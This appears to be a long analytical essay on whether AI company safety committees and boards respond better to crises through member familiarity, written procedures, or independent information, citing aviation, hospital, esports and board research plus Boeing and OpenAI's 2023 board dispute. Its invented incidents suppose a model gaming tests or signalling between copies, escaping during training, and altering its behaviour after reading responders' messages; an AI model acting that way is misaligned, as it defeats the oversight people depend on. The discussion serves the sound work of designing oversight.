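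The US Army had a policy, called battle rostering, of assigning helicopter crew members to each other for long periods. Leedom and Simon (1995), in *Improving Team Coordination*, combined three studies of military aviators. Two measured the effect of standardised training in specific crew behaviours, and the third measured the effect of making crew members more familiar with each other. They concluded that the training produced better coordination and performance than battle rostering did. This is the most direct support for the second view, although it relies on comparing results across studies rather than on a single trial of one policy against the other. The tanker-crew study by Barker and colleagues is consistent with this conclusion. Its fixed crews did slightly worse, and its observers saw no difference in how well the two groups worked as crews.

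A common standard requires a lot of paperwork. The Army's *Exportable Evaluation Package* contains guidance for writing scenarios, a checklist of crew behaviour, rating instructions and grade slips, so that different examiners can judge different crews the same way. No comparable standard exists for judging how a board handled an emergency.

Training doesn't make all new crews equally good. In *Setting the tone*, Zijlstra, Waller and Phillips (2012) filmed 18 newly formed two-pilot crews during about 17 minutes of preparation for a simulated flight. For each ten-second interval, they recorded what each pilot did, such as giving a command, asking or answering a question, or laughing. They then used software to search for sequences that recurred more often than chance would produce, such as one pilot asking a question and the other answering. After the flight, an instructor rated seven crews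 as effective and eleven as less effective.

The effective and less effective crews spoke about equally often, and the share of their talk that followed a pattern didn't differ significantly. But the effective crews' exchanges were steadier in length and complexity, and went back and forth more. The less effective crews averaged 1.9 patterns that involved only one pilot, compared with 0.4 in the effective crews. Typically, a pilot asked a question, got no reply and answered it himself. Most of this talking to oneself came from the pilot who wasn't flying, although the researchers had suspected domineering pilots at the controls.

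The study can't prove that the first minutes decide how a team will perform, though people often cite it as proof. Zijlstra and colleagues ran five one-tailed tests and accepted a 10% chance of at least one false positive among them, so each test needed a p-value of no more than 0.10 ÷ 5 = 0.02. Three passed, with p-values of 0.012, 0.018 and 0.019. At the more usual 5%, the threshold would have been 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01, and none would have passed. The instructors' ratings also covered the preparation phase and were largely about communication, so they partly measured the same early talk that was used to predict them. The participants were students who had never flown in a crew before. As Psych Safety's *Setting the Tone* points out, the exercise played down the ranks of captain and first officer, so it provides little evidence about whether a junior pilot will challenge a senior one.

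Other research points the same way. Psych Safety's *Crisis-Ready Teams*, a summary of work by Waller and Kaplan, reports that medical teams did worse when the lead physician lectured new colleagues before the patient arrived, and better when the talk was more balanced. The best crisis teams with members from several professions also started more slowly. They spent longer settling roles and sharing information, while weaker teams began making decisions early and then wandered. A committee of a general, a lawyer, a technology executive and two computer scientists also spans several professions, so it would probably do well to spend the first ten minutes of an emergency call settling who does what, even though that will feel like a waste of time.

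### When nobody can cover for anyone else

A sharp division of labour can slow a team down. *Cognitive versatility and adaptation to fluid participation in hospital emergency department teams* (Aggarwal, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) examined 342 teams in a small American emergency department. About half included a nurse practitioner, who can do a nurse's work and most of a doctor's. The rest had only nurses and one attending physician, whose duties barely overlapped. The teams without a nurse practitioner left about three more patients for the next shift, where the average was eight, after adjusting for workload, staffing and how often the team members had recently worked together. Their patients also stayed longer.

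The result depends on the model adjusting correctly for how busy each shift was, because the hospital scheduled nurse practitioners for its busiest hours. In the raw figures, teams without a nurse practitioner handed over fewer patients, and this reverses only after the adjustment. A nurse practitioner also adds a skilled worker to the team, regardless of how much their role overlaps with others. Still, Aggarwal and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that everyone else has to wait when the only person who can do a job is overloaded.

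OpenAI's SSC had this weakness until Christiano joined. If Kolter had been ill or unreachable, no other member could have questioned the company's researchers in his place. The committee still depends heavily on Nakasone for security.

Overlap between roles can depend on acquaintance. *Clarifying workforce flexibility from a division of labor perspective* describes an emergency department where doctors and nurses shared tasks freely, and attributes this to a stable core of experienced staff who had learned each other's roles by working together. Familiarity also helped in departments with well-defined roles. In the data of Aggarwal and colleagues, each additional recent shift that the average pair had shared was associated with 0.28 fewer patients handed over. Knowledge at Wharton reports a similar finding by Hummy Song, Song-Hee Kim and Valentine from 111,491 visits to another emergency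 department. Teams that had worked together before discharged patients faster, even though every doctor and nurse had a clear role.

Song and her colleagues also found that work slowed when nurses and residents had previously worked with many different attendings, perhaps because each attending worked differently. The effect was weaker for cases with a standard course of treatment, such as a broken leg. Procedures therefore seem to make up for unfamiliarity best where they leave little to discretion. At least in hospitals, roles and procedures let strangers do acceptable work, but they don't fully replace acquaintance, which makes the work somewhat better.

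### From the cockpit to the boardroom

Zijlstra and colleagues have in mind teams with four features: the members know their complex working environment well, they are under obvious time pressure, their roles are stable while the people change, and their tasks call for well-drilled skills that fit together. An incident-response group at an AI company can have all four. A board is under time pressure in some crises, but its people are stable and its roles are vague, which is nearly the reverse of a cockpit crew. You can infer from the title "director" that someone may ask questions and vote, but not who will read the logs, telephone the head of safety, or draft the order to halt.

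| What two pilots share when they first meet | The nearest thing that directors or trustees have | What someone would have to write down or teach |
|---|---|---|
| A licence to do this work | Legal duties, but no licence; expertise from other careers | A minimum knowledge of model testing, security and the body's own powers |
| Long training to one standard, with regular tests | Training in different professions, to different standards | Joint training, and an assessor who can tell a member that she did badly |
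| Roles that fit together | A chair, and members with equal votes | Who gathers facts, who argues the other side, who speaks to management, and who stands in for each |
| A checklist for emergencies | Rules on notice, quorum and voting | The questions to settle before halting or resuming an activity |

Quorum and voting rules already let directors who dislike or hardly know each other reach a valid decision. Nakasone, a general, and Seligman, a lawyer, also bring habits from professions that drill their members, though those habits differ. The SSC's unpublished charter may assign more roles than the public agreements, which single out only the chair. Anthropic's trustees all have the same job of choosing directors, so their title is even less informative about who does what.

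Most of the measures in the table's last column are easy to adopt. A committee could agree on deputies and a list of questions in an afternoon. Joint training is harder, because a pilot flies every week and has a career that depends on passing the tests, while a director with a full-time job elsewhere may see one emergency in a whole term. Unused skills fade, so directors would have to repeat the training and accept being graded.

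Even then, a board has to combine its members' knowledge more than a crew does, and written roles can't remove that difference. Valentine and Edmondson asked why pods had worked so well at City Hospital when similar mixed teams in product development had an uneven record. One reason they gave is that emergency staff don't need to combine much of their knowledge. The doctor decides on the diagnosis and the nurse carries out the orders, and in some cases the law sets that division of work. Product developers have to combine what several specialists know into one answer. A safety committee has to do the same with one member's view of the model's behaviour, another's view of an intruder's abilities and a third's reading of the law. Written roles can ensure that each member speaks, but the others may still not understand what they hear.

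The second view is strongest for technical incidents, because engineers with drilled roles do the urgent work and the committee needs only a few fixed jobs of its own. Procedures also help with release decisions, which recur often enough for a checklist to improve with use. They help least in a leadership dispute. Written rules can settle who calls the meeting and who speaks to the staff, but directors must rely almost entirely on judgement to decide whether a chief executive still deserves their confidence, and the chief executive is the person who normally briefs them.

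## Third view: information, time and independence matter more than acquaintance

The first two views are about how directors work with each other, but on the third view, their relationship with management matters more. Pilots can read their own instruments, and a trauma team has the patient in front of it, but directors usually depend on managers to tell them that something has gone wrong and how serious it is. If managers tell them late or play the problem down, knowing each other well won't help the directors much.

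People who hold this view make two claims:

1. Boards fail in crises mainly because they hear late, depend on management for their facts and have little time to examine them.
2. Closeness, whether among directors or between directors and managers, costs a board the independence that justifies having one.

If only the first claim is true, getting directors to work together more is harmless, though perhaps a poor use of their few hours. If the second is also true, the extra joint work could leave the board worse off.

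### A group that meets now and then

Forbes and Milliken (1999), in *Cognition and corporate governance*, applied research on small groups to boards. They described a board as a large group of senior people who meet only periodically and whose only job is to make judgements that others carry out. They expected such groups to perform well below what their members' combined knowledge would allow, partly because the members spend so little time together.

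Forbes and Milliken also proposed that boards work best when members are moderately attached to each other, because directors with no attachment don't speak frankly or call each other between meetings, and very attached directors stop arguing. They therefore partly agree with both the first view and the third. However, they had not tested their theory on boards.

Boards differ from action teams in several ways that affect how far the research on cockpits and hospitals applies to them.

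| | Action team | Part-time board or committee | Do findings about action teams carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry out steps that fit together | Judge what others propose, then allow or forbid it | Partly, since both have to pool specialists' knowledge |
| Pace | Seconds to hours, without a break | Days to months, with long gaps between meetings | Only when the board has hours to act |
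| Information | Members see most of it themselves | Managers select most of it and write it up | Poorly, since colleagues can't pass on what nobody has told them |
| Way of deciding | A leader decides, and the others act and warn | Members with equal votes argue until most of them agree | Fairly well on speaking up, poorly on taking orders |
| Feedback | Often within minutes or hours | After years, or never | Poorly, since members can't see who turned out to be right |

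Slow feedback also limits what directors can learn about each other. After thirty meetings, the members of a safety committee may know each other's manner well but still have little idea whose judgments are accurate. An hour of joint work therefore probably builds less transactive memory on a board than in an operating theatre. Its effect on confidence to speak up should carry over to boards better, because people can see at once how a colleague takes criticism.

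### Directors know what managers tell them

American law generally allows directors to rely on what management tells them unless they see warning signs. *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (Larcker, Seru and colleagues, 2025) explains that managers therefore decide what information the board receives and how to frame it, while directors respond with questions. The paper cites a Deloitte study from about twenty years earlier, which found that directors often didn't receive the information they considered most important to the company's performance.

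This dependence may limit what independent directors can achieve. Duchin and colleagues (2010) found that companies did worse with more independent directors when outsiders found it costly to learn about the business. Frontier AI developers are presumably hard for outsiders to understand. The research was about financial performance, though, and independent directors might improve safety even at a company where they reduce profits.

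Larcker and colleagues suggest that AI tools could reduce the dependence by letting directors search the company's records themselves. But directors would need more time to prepare, as companies that have given their boards more information have found. A director who comes across a warning sign may also have a legal duty to follow it up, so some boards may not want unlimited access. Managers could use the same tools to rehearse answers to the board's likely questions. AI developers have a further problem, because an OpenAI director would probably be using an OpenAI model to look for evidence of what OpenAI's models had done wrong, and the committee would need some other way to check the answer.

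### Directors who are busy elsewhere

The effect of directors' time is easier to study because outside events sometimes take that time away. Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors*, used such events as a natural experiment. They started with companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies, from 2000 to 2013. They counted an independent director as distracted if a serious illness or injury, a major award or an upheaval at another company took up a large part of the year. An upheaval counted only if the director had an important role at that other company. They also excluded upheavals at companies with major economic ties to the one under study, so that the same business trouble was less likely to explain both the distraction and the results. The final sample contained 93,665 director-years, according to Cambridge Judge Business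 School.

In a typical year, about 22% of independent directors met this definition. They were 1.2 percentage points more likely than others to miss at least a quarter of board meetings, and more likely to leave the board unexpectedly within two years. When the share of distracted directors rose by one standard deviation, return on assets fell by 2.9% at the median company (for example, from 5.00% to 4.86%). Acquisitions became less profitable and accounting quality fell.

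This is good evidence that time matters separately from acquaintance. Companies usually didn't replace their distracted directors, so most of these boards had the same members, who knew each other as well as before. Accounting suffered mainly when the distracted directors sat on the audit committee, and acquisitions suffered mainly when the distracted directors had acquisition experience. If that pattern holds for safety, the SSC would suffer most when Kolter or Christiano was busy elsewhere.

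A small committee will often have a distracted member. If each of the SSC's five members had a 22% chance of distraction in a given year, and the chances were independent, at least one member would be distracted in 71% of years (1 − 0.78⁵) and at least two in 30%. On OpenAI's full board, the chances may not be independent in the worst cases. If criminals used an OpenAI model to attack banks, Vélez and Vince would have to direct their own banks' response while OpenAI's board needed them.

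However, Masulis and Zhang studied results over a whole year, and a director may well drop everything else for a weekend if she knows the matter is urgent. So their evidence is probably more relevant to how well directors prepare for a crisis, and whether they notice one coming, than to how they behave during one.

### Boeing after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software, acting on a false reading from a single sensor, had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing's board had 132 days to act before 10 March 2019, when the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX that killed 157 people.

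Shareholders later sued the directors on the company's behalf. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on whether the case could go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). At that stage, the court had to accept the shareholders' factual claims as true. It could also infer that a discussion had not taken place if the records Boeing had handed over contained no sign of it. The account below is therefore the shareholders' version, though they drew much of it from Boeing's documents.

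No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Managers had no regular duty to report to the board on safety, and employees' complaints about it didn't reach the directors.

After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, took about a week to write to the directors, and he assured them the aircraft was safe. The board held its first call about the crash on 23 November, the day after Thanksgiving, and made attendance optional. The crash first appeared on the board's formal agenda at a regular meeting in mid-December, seven weeks after it happened. Even then, the directors paid more attention to production, legal matters and publicity than to whether the aircraft was safe to fly. In February they decided to delay any investigation of their own while regulators conducted theirs. They set up a committee to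 examine aircraft safety only after the second crash.

Delaware law makes it very hard to hold directors liable for poor oversight. Shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk, or that they knowingly ignored a warning. The Delaware Court of Chancery let a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors proceed on both grounds. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so the shareholders never had to prove their allegations at trial.

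Several of Boeing's outside directors had served together since 2011 or earlier, far longer than anyone has served on OpenAI's SSC, but this didn't lead them to press Muilenburg about the software. A safety committee that heard directly from Boeing's engineers would probably have helped more than the directors knowing each other better. OpenAI already has a safety committee, but it still gets most of its information through management.

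But the case doesn't fully fit the first claim. The directors had more than four months, and the crash was in the news worldwide. They lacked an explanation of why it had happened, but they could have demanded one. According to *Crisis? What Crisis?*, directors interpret confusing events through "schemas", frames built from their beliefs and existing knowledge. Directors used to discussing production rates may have seen the crash mainly as a threat to production. More information might not have changed that unless somebody on the board was ready to argue for a different interpretation. One disaster also can't show how often boards fail in this way, because crises that boards handle well don't lead to lawsuits.

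### What closeness to management costs

Masulis and Zhang repeated their test on affiliated directors, outsiders who have some other tie to the company. Distraction among these directors had no significant effect on the company's value or other important results, which suggests that their attention had contributed little. But the sample included few of them. The average board had nine directors, seven of them independent, so Masulis and Zhang could have missed a modest effect.

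They also cite research by Coles and colleagues (2014) on co-opted directors, those who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Co-opted directors were poor monitors, even those who formally counted as independent. By this definition, every outside director of the OpenAI Foundation except D'Angelo is co-opted, because only he joined the board before Altman became chief executive in 2019. But the definition depends only on dates, so it would also include a critic whom the other directors recruited to watch the chief executive more closely.

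Research on the 2008 financial crisis is weaker evidence against the second claim than it first appears. *Corporate Governance in the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) compared 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. One reason was that these companies raised more new capital, which benefited their lenders at the expense of existing shareholders. A regulator might well have preferred that decision. OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety questions, so its share price would be just as poor a measure of their performance.

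Financial expertise didn't protect banks either. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. An expert director may understand a risk well and still favour taking it.

None of these researchers measured how much directors had worked with each other. The nearest common measure is average tenure. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found that companies' performance first rose and then fell as the average tenure of their outside directors increased. Forbes and Milliken's theory would predict this pattern, but tenure reflects more than how well directors know each other. A director who has served for fifteen years also knows the business and the managers better than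 a newcomer does, and she may be out of date. The later fall could come from directors' closeness to management rather than to each other.

### Old teams and new ideas

Researchers have also looked for costs of familiarity in creative work. Uzzi and Spiro (2005), in *Collaboration and Creativity*, studied the network of artists who made Broadway musicals from 1945 to 1989. They measured how closely the whole industry resembled a "small world", in which people who belong to several tight groups of collaborators connect those groups to each other:

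*Q* = (actual clustering ÷ clustering in a random network) ÷ (actual path length ÷ path length in a random network)

Clustering is how often two artists who have both worked with a third have also worked with each other. Path length is the average number of steps between two artists through shared collaborators. In 1945, clustering was 3.7 times the random level and path length was 1.4 times, so *Q* was about 2.6.

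Shows did best at about that level. A musical was roughly 2.5 times as likely to be a hit at a *Q* of 2.6 as at 1.4, near the lowest value in the period. Success fell again at higher values, perhaps because artists who all knew each other recycled the same ideas. Within the range that Uzzi and Spiro observed, too little connection hurt shows more than too much.

Uzzi and Spiro's curve describes the whole industry in a given year, but an essay in Time that applies their research to boards, including OpenAI's, presents it as a finding about individual teams. According to the essay, shows did worst when nobody on the team had worked together before, badly when everybody had, and best in between, for instance when four out of ten possible pairs had. Uzzi and Spiro did measure the share of pairs within each team who had worked together before, and found it had no reliable effect on hits or reviews.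 However, they tested only for a straight-line effect, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the essay.

If the Broadway result applies to AI at all, it probably applies more to the small circle from which companies recruit safety experts than to any one board. People who move between companies bring ideas with them, as artists did between shows. But if everyone in the circle has worked with everyone else, they may also share blind spots.

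Evidence from video games is more relevant because it concerns individual teams. Georgia Tech's *The Paradox of Familiarity* describes a study in which Karthik Ramachandran, Necati Tereyagoglu and Murat Unal examined 752 games, using the credits of more than 100,000 earlier games to trace who had worked together. Familiarity among designers, who come up with the ideas, reduced sales by 15.4%, while familiarity among coordinators, the producers and managers who fit everyone's work together, raised sales by 9.1%. Designers who knew each other well created fewer features, possibly because they shared too many assumptions or kept their objections to themselves.

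The university gives no unit for the increase in familiarity behind these percentages, so they are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. Studios may also keep designers together for certain kinds of game, such as sequels, which might sell differently regardless of who made them.

Directors do both kinds of work. They have to think of objections to a release that management hasn't already answered, and they have to work out who phones whom when they halt a training run at midnight. If committees resemble game studios, members who know each other well could be quicker at organising a halt but worse at finding the reasons for one.

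### Close to each other, distant from management

A supporter of the first view can reply that directors can know each other well without being close to management. Independence rules mainly cover directors' ties to the company and its executives, and they rarely stop outside directors from getting to know each other. Acquaintance might even make directors more independent, because a director can more easily challenge a popular chief executive if she knows that two of her colleagues share her doubts. The familiar teams that Staats and colleagues studied also felt safer taking that kind of risk, although they were students with no boss present.

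The reply is convincing in principle, and it explains why the evidence on co-opted and affiliated directors doesn't count against joint work among outsiders. It doesn't fully answer Forbes and Milliken, because a close group of outsiders can talk itself into a bad decision even when no manager is present.

It is also hard to put into practice, because directors mostly get to know each other at meetings that managers arrange and attend. If managers stay for all of a three-hour monthly meeting, each director spends as much time with them as with the other directors. If managers leave for the last half hour, the directors get only six hours a year alone together. This is even harder for OpenAI's full board, because Altman is a director.

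Advice on handling crises tends to give chairs goals that can conflict. The Swiss business school IMD (2025) recommends that the chair make it safe for directors to challenge and question, but also that the chair and chief executive present a united front. A chair will struggle to do both when the directors' doubts are about the chief executive.

A safety committee can't avoid everyone at the company either, because it needs information from them. A chair who talks to the head of safety every week will probably hear about a problem sooner, but may also adopt that person's assumptions about which problems are serious. Much depends on whom the chair gets to know, because a researcher who runs the tests usually has less reason to play down a bad result than an executive who has promised a launch date, although the company pays both.

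## Does past joint work still help when the crisis is new?

The pilots, surgeons and trauma teams in these studies mostly faced problems their professions already understood. An AI company could face a failure that nobody has seen before, which would weaken the first two views. Having worked together helps people predict what their colleagues will do, but a colleague may behave differently in a situation that is new to her. Procedures help strangers coordinate only if someone has already written one that fits the crisis.

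Uncertainty here means how far a situation departs from what a group has met before and has procedures for. It differs from urgency. When a bus crash sends a dozen badly injured people to a hospital, the staff must act fast, but they know how to treat each injury. When a patient arrives with symptoms that match no known disease, the staff may have plenty of time but not know what to do.

### A surge of patients and a new disease

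Bray, Sangal and King (2025), in *Teams in Crisis*, examined both conditions using records from a large emergency department with several sites. They used records of which staff looked after which patients to build networks of who had worked with whom, and from these determined how familiar each patient's clinicians were with each other. They then looked at how long the clinicians took to make decisions.

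Bray and colleagues used surges of severely ill patients as the low-uncertainty crisis, because staff had far more work than usual but knew how to do it. Their high-uncertainty crisis was the early COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody could say reliably who was infected or which treatments worked. They also looked at uncertainty about individual patients, which can arise on any shift.

Familiar teams decided faster throughout, and familiarity helped more in crises. But its benefit shrank significantly when uncertainty was high, whether or not there was a crisis. In simplified form:

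time saved by familiarity = *b* + *c* − *u*

Here *b* is the time a familiar team saves per decision with a straightforward patient on an ordinary shift, *c* is the extra time it saves in a crisis, and *u* is how much high uncertainty reduces the saving. Suppose, with invented figures, that *b* is 10 minutes, *c* is 5 and *u* is 8. The team would save 15 minutes per decision in a surge (10 + 5), 7 in a new kind of crisis (10 + 5 − 8) and 2 with a puzzling patient on a quiet day (10 − 8). Past joint work would still help in the new crisis, but less than half as much as in the surge.

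Early COVID-19 differed from a surge in other ways besides being new. Staff wore masks and gowns that made it harder to hear and recognise each other, they feared for their own health, and many other patients stayed away. Any of these could have changed how much familiarity helped, but they probably don't explain the whole difference, because familiarity also helped less as uncertainty increased outside the crisis. The researchers didn't assign the teams, so some of the doubts about cause and effect in the surgical studies apply here too.

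A more serious limitation for oversight is that the study measured speed, and a quick decision can be wrong. When a familiar team loses its speed advantage in a strange situation, its shared experience may have stopped helping. Or its members may have noticed that their usual answer doesn't fit and stopped to think, which would be good judgement. We can't tell which from decision times alone. The best crisis teams in Psych Safety's summary started slowly, so they might have looked poor on this measure at first.

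The result therefore bears on whether an oversight body would decide in time, but hardly on whether it would decide well. A committee that lets a company resume training on Saturday night instead of Tuesday has decided quickly, but allowing training to resume may have been the worst mistake it could make.

### When the game changes

Clement and Balachandran (2026), in *Roadmap or Compass*, looked at how well teams performed, and their result is less favourable to the first view. Several researchers had predicted that a temporary team in unfamiliar conditions would benefit especially from members who had worked together before, but the evidence hadn't supported this. Clement and Balachandran suspected that a difference between two kinds of joint work explained why.

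People in tightly coupled roles, such as two people carrying a piano downstairs, depend heavily on what the other is doing. People in loosely coupled roles, such as two teachers at the same school, work towards the same end but depend less on each other. Having worked together in either kind of role can help people communicate. Tightly coupled work also gives them shared routines, which may be hard to drop when conditions change.

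The researchers tested this with data from esports (competitive video gaming), in which professional players were randomly assigned to temporary teams. Some teammates had worked together before, in one kind of role or the other. The game also changed in ways nobody had anticipated, which made conditions unfamiliar without changing the players' history together.

| Team-mates' past work together | Effect in familiar conditions | Effect after an unexpected change |
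|---|---|---|
| In tightly coupled roles | Better performance | Worse performance |
| In loosely coupled roles | Slightly better performance | Much better performance |

These players couldn't pick their team-mates, so the main objection to the surgical studies doesn't apply here. Some doubt remains because chance decided which players met again, but not which roles they had worked in before. Players with a lot of tightly coupled experience may differ from the rest in other ways, for example by having specialised in a style of play that the change made obsolete.

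The esports and hospital results can both be right, even though familiarity turned harmful for some esports teams and only became less useful in the hospital. Suppose tightly coupled experience improves a team's performance by 6 points in familiar conditions and worsens it by 2 in new ones, while loosely coupled experience improves it by 2 and then by 5. Suppose also that 60% of a hospital team's shared experience is tightly coupled. These figures are invented too. The average benefit of familiarity is then:

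- in familiar conditions, (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 2) = 4.4 points
- in new conditions, (0.6 × −2) + (0.4 × 5) = 0.8 points

A researcher who measured only total familiarity would find that its benefit had shrunk but was still positive, as Bray and colleagues did, but would miss that more than half of the team's shared experience was now doing harm. We don't know whether this happened in the emergency department, and the two studies measured different outcomes.

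### How a routine misleads

Suppose two engineers at an AI company have dealt with dozens of alarms together. When a certain alarm goes off, one restarts the job and the other clears the task queue. They are fast because they no longer discuss it. One night a model triggers the same alarm in a way nobody has seen before.

The engineers start their routine because the alarm looks the same as always. Each does his half and assumes the other is doing his, so neither asks whether the alarm still means what it used to. Each also has a reason not to stop and wonder, because stopping would leave his colleague's half unsupported. The restart may also erase the record of what the model did. If the alarm goes off again, they will probably suspect they made a mistake and repeat the routine more carefully.

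Two engineers who had worked together more loosely would know each other's strengths and ways of explaining things, but they would have no shared habit for responding to this alarm. They would have to talk about it, and one might then mention that something looked odd.

Transactive memory, the members' knowledge of who can answer which questions, has a similar weakness. It helps only when a question falls within some member's field. When a failure is of a new kind, the group may ask the member whose field sounds closest and accept a confident but wrong answer.

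Members of a safety committee seem to work together mostly in the loose way. Each member reads the papers, asks questions and votes without depending on what a colleague is doing at that moment. If the esports result carries over, the time the SSC's longer-serving members have spent reviewing releases could be more useful in a strange crisis than in an ordinary one. The engineers on shift would then be at greater risk than the committee of following an old routine.

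There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, committees have routines too. Directors who are used to hearing management present test results, then approving a release or asking for a delay, may treat a model's escape during training as another release review and wait for management to present. Second, professional players have presumably spent far more hours playing together than directors spend in meetings, so a little loosely coupled experience may not be enough to help.

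### Threat rigidity

Stress can make a bad routine harder to abandon. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organisations tend to react to a threat by restricting information and constricting control. They pay attention to fewer things and interpret them in familiar terms, and fewer, more senior people make the decisions. Both reactions push a group towards whatever it already does best. That helps if the threat is familiar, but does harm if the situation has changed so much that the old response no longer works.

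On an oversight body, constricted control might mean that the chair and the chief executive settle the matter by phone and tell the other members afterwards. This could be the right approach if the company understands the failure; fire services, for example, deliberately put one person in command. But it excludes the members most likely to ask awkward questions, which is a problem when nobody understands the failure.

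The theory is based on earlier research on people under stress, little of which involved boards. In laboratory experiments, groups in a crisis have shown some of the same tendencies, drawing closer together, taking in less information and being led more autocratically. The theory is also easy to apply after the fact, because almost any failure to change course looks like threat rigidity. Boeing's directors, for example, seem to fit the theory because they concentrated on production and publicity after the first 737 MAX crash.

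Knowing each other may or may not protect directors from this. Directors who feel safe contradicting each other could keep unwelcome information in the discussion. But a close group that feels under attack may stop listening to outsiders, and a board might well feel attacked if its company's model has just caused harm and reporters are calling.

### When several teams have to work together

A serious incident at an AI company would involve engineers, security staff, lawyers, executives and directors. Each group has its own leaders and priorities. The lawyers, for instance, may want to say nothing while the security staff want to warn other companies. Researchers call such a group of teams a multi-team system. The usual example is the police, fire and ambulance services responding to a disaster, and their commanders may have little experience working together.

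Even if the members of each team have worked together for years, most pairs of people in the whole system may be near-strangers. For example, eight engineers, four executives and a safety committee of five make 17 people, who form 136 pairs (17 × 16 / 2). Of these, 44 are within a single group (28 among the engineers, 6 among the executives and 10 on the committee). The other 92, about two thirds, connect people from different groups.

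*Teamwork in Extreme Environments* (Brown, 2020) reports studies of such systems by Brown, Nicola Power and Stacey Conchie, who used realistic simulations with emergency-service commanders and with students. In one, three groups with members from several agencies managed the response to a simulated terrorist attack. The researchers mapped who spoke to whom and compared how often each group's members helped or hindered coordination as the exercise went on.

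Another study examined familiarity during an exercise in which participants received new information through written messages and phone calls. The researchers recorded, among other things, whether participants made decisions jointly, whether they shared information relevant to the task, and whether their priorities conflicted. Brown concluded that familiarity eased some of the difficulties of working across teams.

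This is encouraging for AI companies, because it concerns relationships between people in different organisations, which a crisis response would depend on. But the analysis relied on correlations and regressions. Although it adjusted for participants' personality traits and values, people who already know each other may differ in other ways, such as experience. The researchers also judged participants' behaviour, but a group can share information well and still reach the wrong decision. Emergency services plan for major incidents, so even a terrorist attack is probably less new to them than an unfamiliar AI failure would be to a company's directors.

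### Two invented incidents

In the first incident, someone uses an engineer's stolen login at two in the morning to download internal files. The company has a playbook for this. Staff cancel the login, end every session that used it, find out what the intruder opened, replace any exposed keys and tell the people who need to know. The safety committee hears about it the next day.

In the second case, copies of a model working on unrelated tasks all start adding the same meaningless line to their files, and their test scores go up. The line breaks no rule, so no alarm goes off. An engineer notices after two days, but nobody knows whether the line is a harmless quirk, a way of cheating on the tests or a signal between copies. Managers ask the committee whether training should continue in the meantime.

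| Research | Stolen login | Strange model | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department decisions | People who know each other decide faster, and the advantage is larger than on an ordinary day | They still decide faster, but the advantage is smaller | Measures speed, not correctness |
| Esports teams | Tightly coupled experience helps; loosely coupled experience helps a little | Tightly coupled experience does harm; loosely coupled experience helps a lot | Games have fixed goals and a clear winner |
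| Threat rigidity | Falling back on the playbook, with one person in charge, works well | The same reaction gets in the way of finding out what is happening | A general theory, not a test of boards |
| Multi-team exercises | Ties between engineers, security staff and lawyers make it easier to share information | Probably the same, if the new situation doesn't outweigh it | Simulations that measured behaviour, not results |

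How well the directors know each other hardly matters for the stolen login, because the staff on shift do nearly all the work. The first two views both predict that these staff will do well if they have practised together and know their roles.

The strange model is a much harder case, and no playbook covers it. The second view is still partly useful here, because a rule about who may decide works even when procedures for known failures don't apply. If any two committee members can call a meeting within three hours, they can do so whether or not anyone understands the model. Having worked together would probably help the members discuss the problem, but not work out what the line means. For that they would need to see the files and speak to the engineer who noticed it, so the third view's emphasis on information seems right in this case.

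Responders may also not know at first which kind of incident they have. Suppose a company has 100 incidents that look like stolen logins, but five are something new. Following the playbook without further thought saves one hour in each of the 95 ordinary cases and wastes two days in each of the other five, so the responders save 95 hours and lose 240. Checking each incident for five minutes to see whether anything doesn't fit a stolen login would take about eight hours in total, and catching just one of the five would save 48. But the responders have little reason to start checking, because the playbook has been right 19 times out of 20.

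None of this research involved directors or AI incidents, so these predictions are only educated guesses. A capable model might also react to what the responders do. For example, if it could read the company's internal messages, it might change its behaviour once the responders started discussing it, which a virus or a change to a video game can't do.

Uncertainty also tends to fall as a crisis goes on. Hospitals knew much more about COVID-19 after a year than in its first weeks, and had written procedures for it. If an AI company's staff learn what caused a failure, past joint work and drilled procedures should become more useful again. The decision to resume an activity usually comes after some of that learning, so a safety committee may face less uncertainty than the engineers who had to contain the failure, if it waits for their findings.

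## OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. These directors had not faced such a leadership dispute before, but boards often dismiss chief executives, so shared experience and standard procedures should both have been useful.

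Much of the evidence emerged in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, an early funder, accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The outcome didn't depend on whether the four directors had handled Altman's firing well. Several witnesses were defending their own conduct, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four, still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers.

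### Years in office, but little contact

The board had six members. Altman, Sutskever (the chief scientist) and Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo (who is still on the board), Helen Toner (a researcher at a Georgetown University think tank) and Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur).

McCauley joined the board in November 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). D'Angelo had joined earlier that year, and Sutskever, a founder, served with both for about five years. Toner joined in September 2021. When these four dismissed Altman, each pair had served together for an average of about 43 months (three pairs for about 60 months and three for about 26). The four longer-serving members of OpenAI's present safety committee have overlapped for only 28 months.

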